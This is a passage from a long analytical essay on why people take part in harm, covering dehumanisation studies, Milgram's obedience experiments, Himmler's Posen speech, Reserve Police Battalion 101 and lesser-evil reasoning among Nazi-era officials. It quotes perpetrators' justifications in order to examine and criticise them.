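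The interviews show fairly clearly that these men could kill before they had stopped seeing their victims as people. The interviews are weaker evidence about how the men saw their victims afterwards. Most of the remarks Luft quotes are about getting used to killing, as members of American execution teams also did, and a man can get used to killing without changing his mind about the victim. Ignace's remark is one of the few that are plainly about the Tutsi. A man could also ask for his parents-in-law to be spared while despising Tutsi in general, since prejudiced people often make exceptions for those they know.

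A convicted killer may also have a reason to say that he was a good neighbour until the killing changed him. Some of that is believable, because nearly 70% of the perpetrators in Straus's survey had a Tutsi relative. But we can't tell from 31 interviews how many killers changed in this way, and Luft doesn't treat the interviews as a representative sample.

### Beef, lamb and the minds of cows

Researchers can't ethically have people kill their neighbours, but they can study how people think about the animals they eat. Most people are willing to eat beef, yet most also like animals and dislike the thought of hurting them. Psychologists call this conflict the meat paradox. Thinking that cows have little mental life would make the conflict easier to live with. Although cows aren't human, this would be another case of thinking less of a victim in order to feel better.

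Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues (2012), in *Don't Mind Meat?*, first had students rate 32 animals. The more mind an animal seemed to have, the less willing people were to eat it (a correlation of -0.42) and the more wrong they thought eating it would be (0.80). This fits the theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that people prefer to eat animals they already think have little mind.

In the second study, 66 meat eaters rated the minds of a cow and a sheep on a seven-point scale. They read that one would be moved to another field to graze and that the other would go to an abattoir to be butchered. The grazing animal averaged 4.30 and the one bound for slaughter 4.08. The 57 vegetarians rated the two animals almost the same (5.06 and 5.07), as one would expect if meat eaters were defending what they eat.

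The third study tested whether people rate an animal lower when they are about to eat its meat. After rating either a cow or a sheep, 120 students wrote an essay about how the other animal becomes meat, with a plate of roast beef or lamb in front of them. Half expected to taste that meat afterwards, and the others expected an apple. They then rated the animal they had written about. Ratings fell from 4.31 to 4.03 among those expecting meat and barely changed among those expecting an apple (4.40 to 4.38). Since everyone wrote the same sort of essay, thinking about slaughter can't explain the difference. Students who lowered their ratings more also reported slightly less negative feeling.

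An earlier experiment in *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status* (Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian, 2010) found a similar effect from actually eating meat. People who had eaten dried beef gave a cow lower moral status than people who had eaten nuts did. Eating beef affected how people saw the cow's mental states only indirectly.

Two teams have since repeated parts of the 2012 work. *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* (Jacobs, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reran the first two studies with 959 American meat eaters and replicated both findings. Participants rated the mental capacities of the animal bound for slaughter at 4.66 on average and those of the grazing animal at 4.81. In both the original slaughter study and its replication, people always rated the animal bound for slaughter second, so some of the drop could come from answering the same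 questions twice. Vegetarians' ratings stayed steady in the original, which counts against that explanation, but the replication included no vegetarians.

In *Meating of the Minds*, Tan, Bastian and Smillie (2024) varied the order in their first study and still found that ratings dropped, from 4.84 to 4.64. Their standardised effect was half the size of the one Jacobs and colleagues had found. In the second study, ratings fell when people saw an animal being slaughtered (4.94 to 4.76), but not reliably when they only read about it (5.01 to 4.97). Lower ratings went with less negative feeling in the second study, but not reliably in the first.

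Tan and colleagues also expected people who care more about animals to feel more conflict and therefore deny animals' minds more. They found no consistent sign of this, which is a problem for the dissonance explanation. People more committed to eating meat did show a larger drop, but only in the second study.

So the effect is probably real but small. Ratings fell by 0.15 or 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, and people who had just been told about the abattoir still thought that cows have minds. The study with the roast meat is the most informative of the three because it varied whether people expected to eat meat themselves, but nobody has replicated it yet.

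### Whose act it was

The better evidence for the reverse hypothesis comes from studies of people's own acts. Davis and Jones's students had insulted someone, Glass's participants had given shocks, and Bastian's students were about to eat meat, whereas Brennan's participants read about what their country does. A British reader can accept that "UK citizens" are fairly responsible for conditions in garment factories and still think that other shoppers are the ones responsible.

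Castano and Giner-Sorolla, and Cehajic and colleagues, reported an effect of group responsibility, but their statistics were so weak that there may be no effect to explain. Brennan and colleagues suggest another possibility, that people respond differently to past atrocities and to ongoing harm. But meat eating is ongoing, and so was the genocide when Luft's interviewees say they changed. Whether the harm is real also seems to matter little, because people have lowered their view of victims in imagined cases too.

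The studies are also hard to compare because they measured different things. Students came to like the victim less, meat eaters saw less of a mind in animals, and Brennan's participants rated emotions. People may look down on those their country harms by deciding that they are lazy or backward, without denying that they can feel hope and remorse. To test whether a person's own part in the harm is what matters, a researcher could have half the participants order a cheap T-shirt, then ask everyone to rate the likeability, minds and emotions of the people who sew such shirts.

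If a person's own part in the harm matters, disparaging the victims should be more common among people who do the harm directly than among those who pay for it. The British participants who read about their own shopping rated garment workers high on fear and sadness, and rated their country's responsibility at 69 out of 100. Many of them presumably still buy the clothes. People that far from the harm may not need to think poorly of the victims to keep contributing to it.

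## When do participants believe the harm is right?

People who think the harm is right, like an executioner who believes that murderers deserve to die, don't feel guilty about it, so they don't need to think less of the victim to feel better.

In *Virtuous Violence* (2015), the anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai argue that people usually hurt or kill because they feel they ought to. They call this violence "moral" to describe how it seems to the attacker, not to say that he is right. In a review also titled *Virtuous Violence*, Knight (2015) writes that, according to the theory, conflict comes from too much morality rather than too little.

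On this theory, people use violence to start, protect, repair or end relationships, and different relationships bring different duties. In a close-knit group, an attack on one member calls for revenge by all. In a hierarchy, superiors punish disobedience and subordinates fight when told to. Equals return a blow for a blow. Other relationships depend on proportion, as when a commander weighs how many civilian deaths a target is worth. The theory also covers violence that isn't punishment, as when older members of a club beat a recruit because they think everyone who joins should go through it.

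The main objection is that Fiske and Rai mistake justifications for motives. A man who hits his wife in a jealous temper has an incentive to say afterwards that she had disrespected him. Fiske and Rai argue that people have these moral feelings when they act, but much of the evidence is what attackers said later or what their culture approves of. The evidence would be stronger if an attacker had said the same thing in private beforehand, or had suffered greatly for the violence and gained nothing else from it.

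The theory is also very flexible. It offers so many relationships and duties to choose from that it is hard to think of an assault that could not be called moral. Robbery is the obvious exception, and Rai's later thumb-breaking experiments did distinguish harming someone for money from harming them as punishment.

### Himmler on staying decent

On 4 October 1943, Heinrich Himmler spoke for three hours to high-ranking SS men in Posen (now Poznań, Poland), according to German History in Documents and Images' *Excerpt from Himmler's Speech to the SS-Gruppenführer at Posen*. He told them that most of them knew what it was like to see a hundred corpses lying together, or five hundred, or a thousand. In the translation on the history website page *Himmler's Posen speech*, he says that enduring this and having "remained decent" has "made us tough". He called it a glorious chapter in their history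 that nobody could ever write.

Himmler justified the killing by saying that if Jews were still in Germany's cities, they would be acting as saboteurs and agitators during the bombing. He claimed a moral right and a duty to destroy a people who, he said, wanted to destroy the Germans. He praised SS men for mass murder but held them strictly to a rule against stealing. He said none of them had the right to take so much as a watch or a cigarette from the victims for himself, and that those who had done so would die.

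In his speech at Posen, Himmler treated pity as a temptation. In the translation by The History Place, he mocks the "eighty million good Germans" who all support extermination but each want to spare one "decent Jew". He also recalled the purge of June 1934, when the SS had shot its own comrades. *Heinrich Himmler's speech at Posen* (Hicks, 2015) reproduces the passage, in which he says that the purge made everybody shudder and that everyone would do it again if ordered. Hannah Arendt later observed that this way of talking let killers turn their pity on themselves, by thinking about the terrible things they had to watch instead of those they did.

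The speech is evidence of what Himmler wanted his officers to feel, and he had practical reasons for making it. The war was going badly, and nobody who had heard him could claim ignorance later. He also told them never to speak of the killing in public, which suggests he knew that many people would not find it glorious. Still, his listeners already knew about the killing, so he was not hiding it from them. He is unlikely to have told them they were decent if he thought they did not care whether they were.

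### Milgram's shock machine

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments began at Yale in 1961, the year of Eichmann's trial. Psychologists have argued ever since about whether his participants did something horrible for a cause they believed in, like Himmler's ideal SS man, or just did what they were told.

Robbins describes the procedure in *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*. Each volunteer met a mild-mannered 47-year-old accountant who seemed to be another volunteer but worked for Milgram. They drew slips to decide who would be the "teacher" and who would be the "learner" in a study of memory, and both slips said "teacher". The experimenter, a 31-year-old biology teacher in a grey coat, strapped the accountant into a chair in the next room and attached an electrode to his wrist.

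The participant sat at a machine with 30 switches, running from 15 to 450 volts. The labels went from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only "XXX". He felt a real 45-volt shock himself. He then tested the learner on pairs of words, and for each mistake he had to announce the voltage, press the next switch and read out the right answer. The learner received no shocks, but in most versions the participant heard him grunt, then scream and demand to be let out, and finally fall silent.

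If the participant hesitated, the experimenter used up to four set phrases, beginning with "Please continue" and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on." The session ended if the participant still refused after the fourth.

In the baseline version, 26 of 40 participants (65%) continued to 450 volts. Milgram ran more than twenty versions, and the results varied enormously. These are some of the figures from his book *Obedience to Authority* (1974):

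| What Milgram changed | Participants who continued to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 65% |
| The learner sat in the same room | 40% |
| The participant had to hold the learner's hand on a metal plate | 30% |
| The study took place in a run-down office, not at Yale | 48% |
| The experimenter gave his instructions by telephone | 21% |
| Two experimenters disagreed about whether to go on | 0% |
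| The participant chose the voltage | 3% |
| Somebody else pressed the switch while the participant helped with the test | 93% |

Hardly anyone used the highest voltage when they could choose for themselves, so the participants were not looking for an excuse to hurt someone. When another person pressed the switch, 37 of 40 participants (93%) went on helping until the end. This figure is the most relevant to contributors who never touch a victim.

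Later researchers have found similar obedience in a shorter version of Milgram's experiment, which stops at 150 volts to spare participants the worst of the stress. In Jerry Burger's 2009 study, 70% were ready to go past that point, compared with 82.5% in the equivalent Milgram experiment, according to FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*.

### Was it obedience or helping?

Milgram's own explanation was that people can enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's will. They stop feeling responsible, much as in Bandura's displacement of responsibility, and don't need to believe the harm is right.

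Some laboratory evidence supports part of this. *Obedience induces agentic shifts by increasing the perceived time between own action* (Akyüz, Marien and colleagues, 2024) reports that people acting under orders feel that more time passes between what they do and its result. Psychologists take this as an indirect sign that people feel less in control, but people can feel less in control without feeling blameless.

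Milgram also asked participants to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering between the experimenter, the learner and themselves. Fully obedient participants assigned only slightly more responsibility to the experimenter than to themselves. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, defend the agentic state by pointing out that participants were asked after the experiment, when they had had time to blame themselves. That is possible, though people usually have more reason to shift blame after an event than to accept it.

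Other evidence counts against Milgram's claim that participants stopped noticing the victim. In a virtual-reality version of the experiment, people tried to help the learner by stressing the correct answer as they read out the choices. One of the researchers, Megan Birney, says in the University of St Andrews' *New study changes the way we understand the psychology of obedience* that this refutes the claim.

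The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher offer a rival explanation, engaged followership, in which participants continued because they identified with the experimenter and thought that science was worth some unpleasantness. Reicher, Haslam and Smith, in *Working Toward the Experimenter*, connect this with historical research suggesting that people who serve tyrants often share their leaders' goals and show initiative in pursuing them. Engaged followership could explain why fewer people obeyed in a shabby office than at Yale. It could also explain how participants responded to the four phrases. People continued when told that the experiment needed them, but according to Haslam and Reicher, none did after the fourth phrase, the only direct order, which said that they had no choice.

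Grzyb and Dolinski reply that a polite request from someone in authority can work as a command. They also think the fourth phrase failed partly because participants had been promised they could leave. Either explanation would fit the tapes.

Haslam, Reicher and colleagues, in *'Happy to have been of service'*, find further support in the archive at Yale. Milgram had posted a survey to his participants, and the researchers argue that the replies most need explaining for how happy people were to have taken part. But Jarrett (2017), in *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the "obedience experiments" were not*, points out that people completed the survey weeks or months after the experiment, when Milgram had already explained what the research was for. By then they knew that the learner was fine, and someone who had apparently spent an evening torturing him would be glad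 to hear that it had helped science.

Experiments on engaged followership have had mixed results. Birney (2022), in *Engaged followership and toxic science*, reports four studies using an online substitute for the shocks. In the first two, people completed more of an unpleasant task when they thought it was for neuroscience rather than social science, but the other two gave less clear support. Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues (2025), in *Doubting the power of prestige*, followed Milgram's procedure much more closely, stopping at 150 volts. They told some participants that the study was scientific and others that it was for marketing, and ran some sessions away from a university. Neither change made a significant difference to obedience. It is strange that so many people gave the shocks for marketing if they do so because they believe in the science.

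### What participants said straight afterwards

The actor who played the experimenter interviewed many participants within minutes of the last shock. Turowetz and Hollander, in *Explaining Milgram*, analysed 91 of these recordings, 46 of them with people who had continued to the end. Of those 46, 72% said at least once that the learner was not really being harmed and 59% said they were following instructions. Only 24% mentioned the importance of the experiment. One man said that if it had been that serious, the experimenter would have stopped him.

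Few participants described themselves as having done something hard for a good cause. Most said they had not thought it was so bad. Haslam and Reicher, in *A truth that does not always speak its name*, answer that participants trusted the experimenter's assurances because he was a scientist, and that this supports their theory. Hollander and Turowetz (2018), in *Multiple compliant processes*, argue instead that several things made people comply. This seems the safer conclusion, because participants could trust the experimenter without sharing his goals, just as passengers trust a pilot without sharing the airline's. They could equally have assumed that Yale would not let them kill anyone.

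The interviews are imperfect evidence too. The interviewer had just given the participants their instructions, so telling him "you would have stopped me" was also a way to blame him. Lönnqvist (2026), in *Manufacturing Pessimism*, cites research showing that interviewers kept pressing participants until they described their actions as obedience. If so, even the 59% may be too high.

### Did they believe in the shocks?

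Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata, compared how much shock people gave with how far they believed the shocks were real, but Milgram never published the analysis. Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2020) found it in the archive and reanalysed the data in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*. In 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, people who fully believed the learner was in pain gave lower shocks on average than people who had doubts. Dolan (2019) reports in *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments cast doubt on his claims* that, across 656 questionnaires, 56% of participants had refused at some point, and believers were two and a half times as likely to refuse as doubters.

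Scientific American's *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism* draws the opposite conclusion from Milgram's data. According to the article, obedient and disobedient participants reported very similar levels of belief that the shocks were real. It also argues that people's distress would be hard to explain if they had known the shocks were fake.

The figures in Milgram's 1974 book help explain the disagreement. Among those who refused, 62.5% said they had fully believed the shocks were painful, compared with 47.9% of the obedient. Including those who had some doubts but thought the shocks were probably real, the figures are about 85% and 74%. So most obedient participants thought they were probably hurting someone, but they were less sure than those who refused. This difference may be misleading, because everyone answered afterwards, when those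 who had gone to 450 volts had a good reason to remember having doubts.

Participants' doubts that the learner was in danger are a problem for both theories. In Milgram's theory, participants handed over responsibility for a terrible act, and in Haslam and Reicher's, they accepted a terrible act as necessary for progress. A participant who thought the learner was safe did neither. He sat through an odd and distressing evening because he assumed that a university would not let anything serious happen. He could assume this and still believe the shocks were real, since the experimenter was ready to tell him that there was "no permanent tissue damage".

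This makes the experiments a poor model of a mass shooting, where nobody can doubt the harm, but a better model of an employee who assumes the safety department would have warned of any danger.

### The tapes again

*Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) reports David Kaposi and David Sumeghy's analysis of 136 recorded sessions. They checked whether participants did everything the memory test required: read the question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, give the shock and read out the correct pair. No obedient participant did so throughout. Obedient participants broke the rules in 48.4% of their shock sequences, while those who later refused broke them in 30.6% of theirs before refusing.

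The most common violation was reading the next question while the learner was still screaming. He could not have heard it, so he was bound to get it wrong and receive another shock. Robbins reports that obedient participants did this in 28.7% of the sequences in which the learner protested, compared with 9.4% for other participants. The experimenter rarely corrected them.

These participants were remarkably careless, which suggests they weren't devoted to the science. A keen assistant would want the learner to hear the question. But the tapes don't show why participants rushed. Kaposi and Sumeghy accept that the cause could have been stress or forgetfulness, and a frightened person who believes in the research might also hurry to get it over with. They also suggest that the experimenter's silence was a kind of coercion, because it implied that only the shocks mattered.

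The experimenter's coercion was quiet. In an earlier study of 140 sessions, which Medical Xpress (2021) describes, he hardly ever tried to inspire or bully participants. When he argued, they tended to leave.

Embarrassment may instead account for much of this, because people find it hard to walk out on someone to his face. Grzyb and Dolinski cite a comparison of Milgram's versions in which an average of 11% of participants finished when they could stop without a direct clash with the experimenter, and 55% when they could not. The versions also differed in other ways, so embarrassment may not explain the whole gap. Someone who continues out of embarrassment may think all along that the harm is wrong.

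Grzyb and Dolinski's own experiment points weakly in a similar direction. Half of the 80 participants spent about eight minutes teaching the learner his syllables before testing him. Nine of these 40 refused to go on to 150 volts, compared with four of the 40 who only tested him. That difference could easily be chance, but those who had taught him also needed more prompting (p = 0.025). Perhaps they felt more responsible for his mistakes, as the researchers suggest, or had come to like him.

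### The policemen at Józefów

Historians have had a similar argument about men who could not have doubted the harm. Reserve Police Battalion 101 had about 500 men, mostly middle-aged, many of them workers from Hamburg. On 13 July 1942, its commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, close to tears, told them they had to kill the Jews of Józefów, a Polish village. He offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it, and about a dozen stepped forward. The rest of the battalion rounded up the village's Jews and shot about 1,500 of them, mostly women, children and old people.

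In *Ordinary Men* (1992), Christopher Browning estimates that 10% to 20% of the men assigned to the shooting got out of it, before or after it started. Nobody punished them severely. The others took part in further massacres and deportations, and by the end the battalion had helped kill at least 83,000 people.

Browning thinks conformity explains more than hatred does. Trapp was hardly a forceful authority, but a man who stepped out left the horrible work to his comrades and risked looking like a coward. Those who refused mostly said they were too weak to do it. Few said it was wrong, which would have meant accusing everyone else. On this view, a minority enjoyed killing and most of the rest went along with the group.

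Daniel Goldhagen studied the same battalion in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) and concluded that the men killed Jews because they thought Jews should die. He argued that German culture had long contained an "eliminationist" antisemitism. The policemen were given a chance to refuse, and almost none took it. They humiliated victims when no order required it, and they kept photographs. One captain brought his pregnant new wife to watch a ghetto being cleared, and many of the men objected to her presence. Browning took this as a sign of shame, while Goldhagen thought they were only shocked that a pregnant woman should see such a thing.

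Browning and Goldhagen both relied largely on interrogations of the former policemen by West German prosecutors in the 1960s. Racial hatred was one of the motives that could make a killing murder under West German law, so suspects had a strong reason to deny it. Goldhagen therefore ignored statements in which the men excused themselves, unless other evidence supported them. Browning objected that this nearly guaranteed Goldhagen's conclusion, because it excluded the statements of men who truthfully said they had been reluctant.

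Browning seems to have the better explanation of the first morning. The men had little time to think, and many were distressed and drank heavily afterwards. But their distress does not show that they thought the killing was wrong, since Himmler expected his men to shudder at the killing and still believe in it. Goldhagen is right that fear of looking weak does not explain why someone would humiliate a victim or keep a photograph of the humiliation. His larger claim about German culture is harder to accept, since Romanian soldiers and Ukrainian and Baltic auxiliaries also killed Jews in large numbers.

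People can also conform out of conscience. A policeman who fired because he would not leave the job to his friends was acting out of loyalty, and he need not have thought that the Jews of Józefów deserved to die. Fiske and Rai could call his violence morally motivated, but they could say the same of a policeman who hated Jews, so their theory does not settle the argument between Browning and Goldhagen.

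An order to stop killing might show whether a man was a conformist or a believer. A conformist would stop when the group did, but a believer might want to continue, as Eichmann did in Hungary. The policemen of Battalion 101 were never tested this way, because they kept receiving orders to kill until hardly any Jews were left in the district.

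## When is choosing the lesser evil a reason, and when is it an excuse?

Himmler wanted his officers to think of killing as a glorious duty, but many people who contribute to harm agree that what they did was bad and say the alternative would have been worse. This lesser-evil reasoning is often right. Nobody thinks a surgeon needs an excuse for amputating a gangrenous foot to save a patient's life. After the war, German officials used the same argument to explain why they had kept their jobs under Hitler.

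### What the argument needs

Suppose Anna is a lawyer in a housing ministry that plans to evict thousands of families from a poor district. She thinks the plan is wrong, but she can get some families with small children exempted. She reasons like this:

1. If I stay, the ministry will evict many families.
2. If I leave, it will evict more.
3. It is better that fewer families lose their homes.
4. So I should stay.

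Anna's lesser-evil argument works only under certain conditions. She must have no better option, such as giving the plans to a newspaper or staying and refusing to draft the worst orders. The harm she prevents must outweigh the harm she does, including any harm she does by being good at her job. Her staying must save the exempted families, which it doesn't if the minister would have spared them anyway to avoid bad publicity. She must also leave when any of these conditions no longer holds.

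Someone can make the lesser-evil argument honestly and still be wrong. Suppose the ministry would do 100 units of harm without Anna, and her exemptions prevent 10. She also drafts eviction orders that hold up in court where a clumsier lawyer's would have failed, which adds 9. People know she is decent, so her presence reassures judges and persuades uneasy colleagues to stay, which adds another 6. With Anna, the ministry does 100 − 10 + 9 + 6 = 105 units of harm, 5 more than without her, even though everything she says about the exemptions is true.

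She will probably notice the 10 exempted families more than the 15 that a worse lawyer would have failed to evict, because the exempted families may write to thank her and nobody can tell which of the evicted families are the 15.

The answer changes if her successor would be just as skilled and respected but would grant no exemptions. Then the ministry would do 115 units of harm without her, and by staying she would prevent 10. (People who use the replacement excuse often take such a successor for granted.)

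People also stay for a chance to prevent harm later. Suppose Anna thinks she has a 3% chance of getting the whole plan cancelled, which would prevent 100 units of harm. On average, that chance prevents 3 units, less than the 5 she is adding now. A 10% chance would prevent 10 units on average, more than she is adding, so whether staying is justified depends largely on how honestly she estimates her chances.

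### Refusing even when the sums come out right

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, would accept Anna's argument if it met all these conditions. Others would still reject it because they believe some acts are wrong whatever they prevent. Kant held this view, as have many religious thinkers. On this view, someone who refuses to hand over an innocent man is not to blame for what the people who demanded him do next.

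The Catholic doctrine of double effect is less strict. It lets people cause harm as a side effect of doing good, but not as the means to it. A doctor may give a dying patient morphine that could shorten her life, because her death is not what relieves the pain. The doctrine would not allow Anna to draft an unjust eviction order, because drafting it is how she keeps her influence.

Absolute moral rules are hard to defend when the stakes are high enough. Many philosophers who reject consequentialism therefore accept that a terrible act could be right if it prevented a catastrophe, but not if it only made the overall outcome slightly better.

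In a well-known 1973 example by Bernard Williams, a traveller named Jim comes upon a captain who is about to have twenty villagers shot. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots the other one himself. Williams thought that Jim should probably do it, but that utilitarians are wrong to find the answer obvious, because it matters that Jim would be the killer. Even a justified choice can leave what Williams called a moral remainder, and something would be wrong with Jim if he felt only pleased about saving the nineteen.

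### Arendt's objection

Many German officials said after the war that they had stayed in their posts to prevent worse things from happening. They accused people who had withdrawn from public life of shirking their responsibilities and thinking only of their own souls. Hannah Arendt answered them in her essay *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (1964).

Hannah Arendt's best-known objection to lesser-evil reasoning is that "those who choose the lesser evil forget very quickly that they chose evil." She thought the Nazi government deliberately exploited this reasoning to help get people used to evil. It introduced its measures against Jews gradually, and officials accepted each one, arguing that refusing to cooperate would make things worse, until nothing worse was possible.

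Arendt allowed that staying in office might have made political sense if insiders had tried to overthrow Hitler very early. But most of the people who used the lesser-evil argument were civil servants, and the government could not have functioned without their expert knowledge. She also denied that they had merely obeyed, as a child does. She argued that an adult who carries out a government's orders supports it, and that the government would have been helpless if enough people had refused.

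Hannah Arendt answered the charge that people who withdrew from public life were irresponsible by arguing that powerlessness is a valid excuse, because nobody has to rescue a country he has no power to rescue. She wrote that these people had asked themselves whether they could live with themselves after doing certain things, and that they refused to murder because they did not want to spend their lives as murderers.

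Arendt's point about support is true of officials as a group, but it is less helpful to one official deciding whether to resign. He cannot make the others resign, and if he leaves while they stay, the government survives and the people he was protecting lose their protection. Her claim about forgetting is a prediction, and it may be wrong about a particular person.

The legal philosopher Luban (2021), in *Complicity and Lesser Evils*, tests Arendt's advice to go home against the lives of two lawyers who stayed. One was Helmuth James von Moltke, an opponent of the Nazis who worked in military intelligence and used international law to argue against war crimes. He once wrote to his wife that he had spent the whole day "fighting like a lion" for the life of a French officer. He spoke up even when outnumbered twenty-five to one, and he persuaded some officials to oppose criminal orders. The Nazis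 executed him in January 1945. Luban finds no war crime that Moltke's legal work aided. If Moltke had gone home, he would have stopped serving the regime, but some of the people he protected might have died.

The other lawyer, Bernhard Lösener, is a much harder case. He joined the Nazi Party in 1930 and became the Interior Ministry's specialist on Jewish affairs. In 1935 he helped draft the Nuremberg Laws, which took full citizenship from Jews and banned them from marrying other Germans. He fought to limit persecution to people with at least three Jewish grandparents, and later claimed that this had protected up to 100,000 people of partly Jewish descent. He also said he had persuaded Himmler to spare 20,000 Jews with non-Jewish spouses from deportation. He wrote that a party zealot in his place would have brought misfortune to countless others.

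Luban thinks Lösener did save lives, but gives several reasons to doubt how many:

- Lösener counted people in registers and censuses, and a favourable classification did not guarantee anyone's safety.
- Himmler may have had other reasons for sparing the 20,000.
- If Germany had won the war, the regime would almost certainly have come for the people he had exempted.
- His superior, Wilhelm Stuckart, was partly on his side and might not have replaced him with a zealot.
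- He held the post for about ten years and had little to say about what he did between his battles over definitions.

Luban adds that Lösener's good work does not make up for the rest of his work, because he probably drafted some of the clauses that persecuted people as well as those that spared them.

Luban also concludes that neither man's judgment decayed as Arendt predicted. This is convincing about Moltke but less so about Lösener, who drafted a letter recommending the sterilisation of all half-Jews. He later explained that the letter was a ruse to save them from death, and that he had first made sure mass sterilisation was technically impossible. This may be true, but a man whose judgment had decayed might have said the same. When he learned in December 1941 that Germans had massacred deported Jews near Riga, he asked for a transfer and told Stuckart that he had a judge in his own breast.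 He kept handling urgent business at the same desk for months, and started his new job only after fifteen months.

Luban concludes that staying can be right, but only for people who actually resist and who have allies and some freedom to act. He warns of what James Thomson, an American official who resigned over the Vietnam War, called the "effectiveness trap". An official keeps quiet about one issue to preserve his influence over the next, and may go on doing so until he retires. *Legal Ethics in Authoritarian Legality*, a reply to Luban, objects that he looks too much at individuals and too little at the structures they work in. The criticism seems fair, because the 15 units of harm that Anna adds depend mostly on what the rest of the ministry does with her work.

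Newland (2021), in *Response*, writes that the choice was familiar from her two years as a lawyer in the US Justice Department under President Trump. Luban reports that Newland had imagined herself in Lösener's position, arguing for exemptions in the Nuremberg Laws and feeling that this justified her work there. The dilemmas are similar, but Luban insists that the two governments are not morally equivalent.

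### Staying on in Berlin

Ernst von Weizsäcker was state secretary at the German Foreign Office from 1938 to 1943, which made him its most senior official under the minister. An American court tried him and twenty others at Nuremberg in the Ministries Trial, according to the Harvard Law School Nuremberg Trials Project's *NMT Case 11*. Weizsäcker said he had stayed in office to keep opposition groups in touch with each other and to help negotiate peace.

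The judges wrote in their *Judgment* (1949), "We believe him." They had good reason to, because two of his confidants, the brothers Erich and Theodor Kordt, had warned the British government of Hitler's plans before the war, at considerable risk. But the judges held that his motives could only reduce his punishment. They reasoned that hoping to get rid of the chief murderer one day does not entitle anyone to consent to a murder now.

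In March 1942, the SS asked the Foreign Office whether it objected to the deportation of 6,000 Jews from France to Auschwitz. The office replied that it did not. Weizsäcker initialled the reply and added that the police should choose the people. At his trial he said that the name Auschwitz had meant nothing to anyone then, and that interned Jews might have been in greater danger in France, where the Germans were shooting hostages. He said this had probably been his reason, but he did not claim to remember thinking it. He also said that the Foreign Office could not have prevented the deportation. The judges pointed out that the SS had specifically asked for objections.

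Even if his work for peace was worth staying for, that didn't mean he had to approve the deportation. He could have stayed and objected. The judges noted that he had a respectable diplomatic argument against it, because it would cause outrage in France and abroad. An objection might have failed or made the SS suspicious of him, but he didn't try one. Someone who thinks he must either sign or resign can easily overlook that he could stay and refuse to sign.

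Later that year, Weizsäcker asked his office for a legal opinion on a plan to strip Dutch Jews of their nationality. The opinion helped to stop the plan, and the judges thought he had probably wanted to obstruct the deportations. But its author also suggested how to conceal the killing, advising the police not to release any information about where deported Jews were or whether they had died. Sweden, which represented Dutch interests in Germany, had been asking to visit the camps after 400 of 600 Dutch Jews sent to Mauthausen died. Weizsäcker never explained why he had left the advice to the police in the opinion, and the deportations went ahead.

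The court sentenced him to seven years in prison by two votes to one, as NZPA's *War Crimes* reported. In December 1949 it withdrew his conviction for crimes against peace and cut the sentence to five years, and he was free by the end of 1950. For decades, many Germans regarded his Foreign Office as a refuge for decent men. In *Das Amt* (2010), the historian Eckart Conze and three colleagues concluded instead that the office had taken an active part in the Holocaust. Some historians found the book too sweeping, mostly because it treated the diplomats as too much alike.

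The same court convicted Stuckart, Lösener's superior. According to JTA's *Nazi Official Responsible in Mass Murder of 6000000 European Jews*, the judges said that officials who drafted decrees in the "comparative peace and quiet of ministerial departments" were guilty, like the camp commanders who carried out the killing.

Franz Schlegelberger, who ran the Justice Ministry in 1941 and 1942, had a better version of the argument, because his prediction came true. He said he had feared that a worse man would replace him if he resigned. The Nuernberg Military Tribunal that tried him found much truth in this. Under his successor, Otto Thierack, the police took over functions of the courts and murdered untold thousands of people.

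The judges still rejected Schlegelberger's defence, writing, "He resigned too late." He was right about his successor, but he had protected the courts by making them do much of what he feared from the police. To keep Hitler's favour and hold off Himmler's police, he had used the courts to persecute and kill Jews and Poles. The judges thought this did a kind of damage that open atrocities do not, because it gave murder the authority of the law.

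According to the judgment published by the Harvard Law School Nuremberg Trials Project, several defendants in his trial said both that they had stayed to resist Himmler and that they had not known what his police were doing. If they did not know what they were holding back, it is hard to see how they could have known that leaving would make things worse.

### Denmark until 1943

Germany occupied Denmark in April 1940 and left its elected government in place. In return, the government cooperated. Danish farms supplied Germany with large amounts of food. Danish police arrested communists, and the Germans later sent about 150 of them to the Stutthof concentration camp. But the government refused to introduce laws against Jews, and Danish Jews never had to wear a yellow star.

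In August 1943, after a wave of strikes and sabotage, the Germans demanded the death penalty for saboteurs. The Danish government refused and stopped functioning. When the Germans tried to round up Denmark's Jews that October, Danes helped more than 7,000 of them escape to Sweden, and the Germans caught fewer than 500.

In *Countrymen* (2013), the historian Bo Lidegaard argues that Denmark's cooperation with the German occupiers made the rescue of its Jews possible. Danish politicians had insisted for three years that the Jews were citizens like any others, which made persecution risky for the occupiers and unthinkable to most Danes. The delay also mattered, because by late 1943 Sweden was willing to take in all the Jews who fled.

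Other historians are less admiring. Hans Kirchhoff showed that the strikes of August 1943 were a revolt against the government's policy as well as against the Germans, so ministers did not stop cooperating solely because they had reached their own limit. Gunnar Paulsson argued that the German authorities did little to prevent the escape of Denmark's Jews. Vilhjálmur Örn Vilhjálmsson found that Danish officials had expelled 21 Jewish refugees to Germany between 1940 and 1943, most of whom died.

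Denmark is still probably the best case for cooperation. Its government had something the Germans wanted, used it to refuse particular demands, and stopped cooperating when the demands became too great. However, much of the harm from its policy fell on people outside the country, since Danish food helped sustain Germany's war. In 2003 the Danish prime minister, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, said that Hitler would very probably have won if everyone had thought like the Danes who cooperated. Several historians complained that he was judging with hindsight, but he had a point, because the policy looks much better if one counts only harm to Danes.

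### How people tilt the scales

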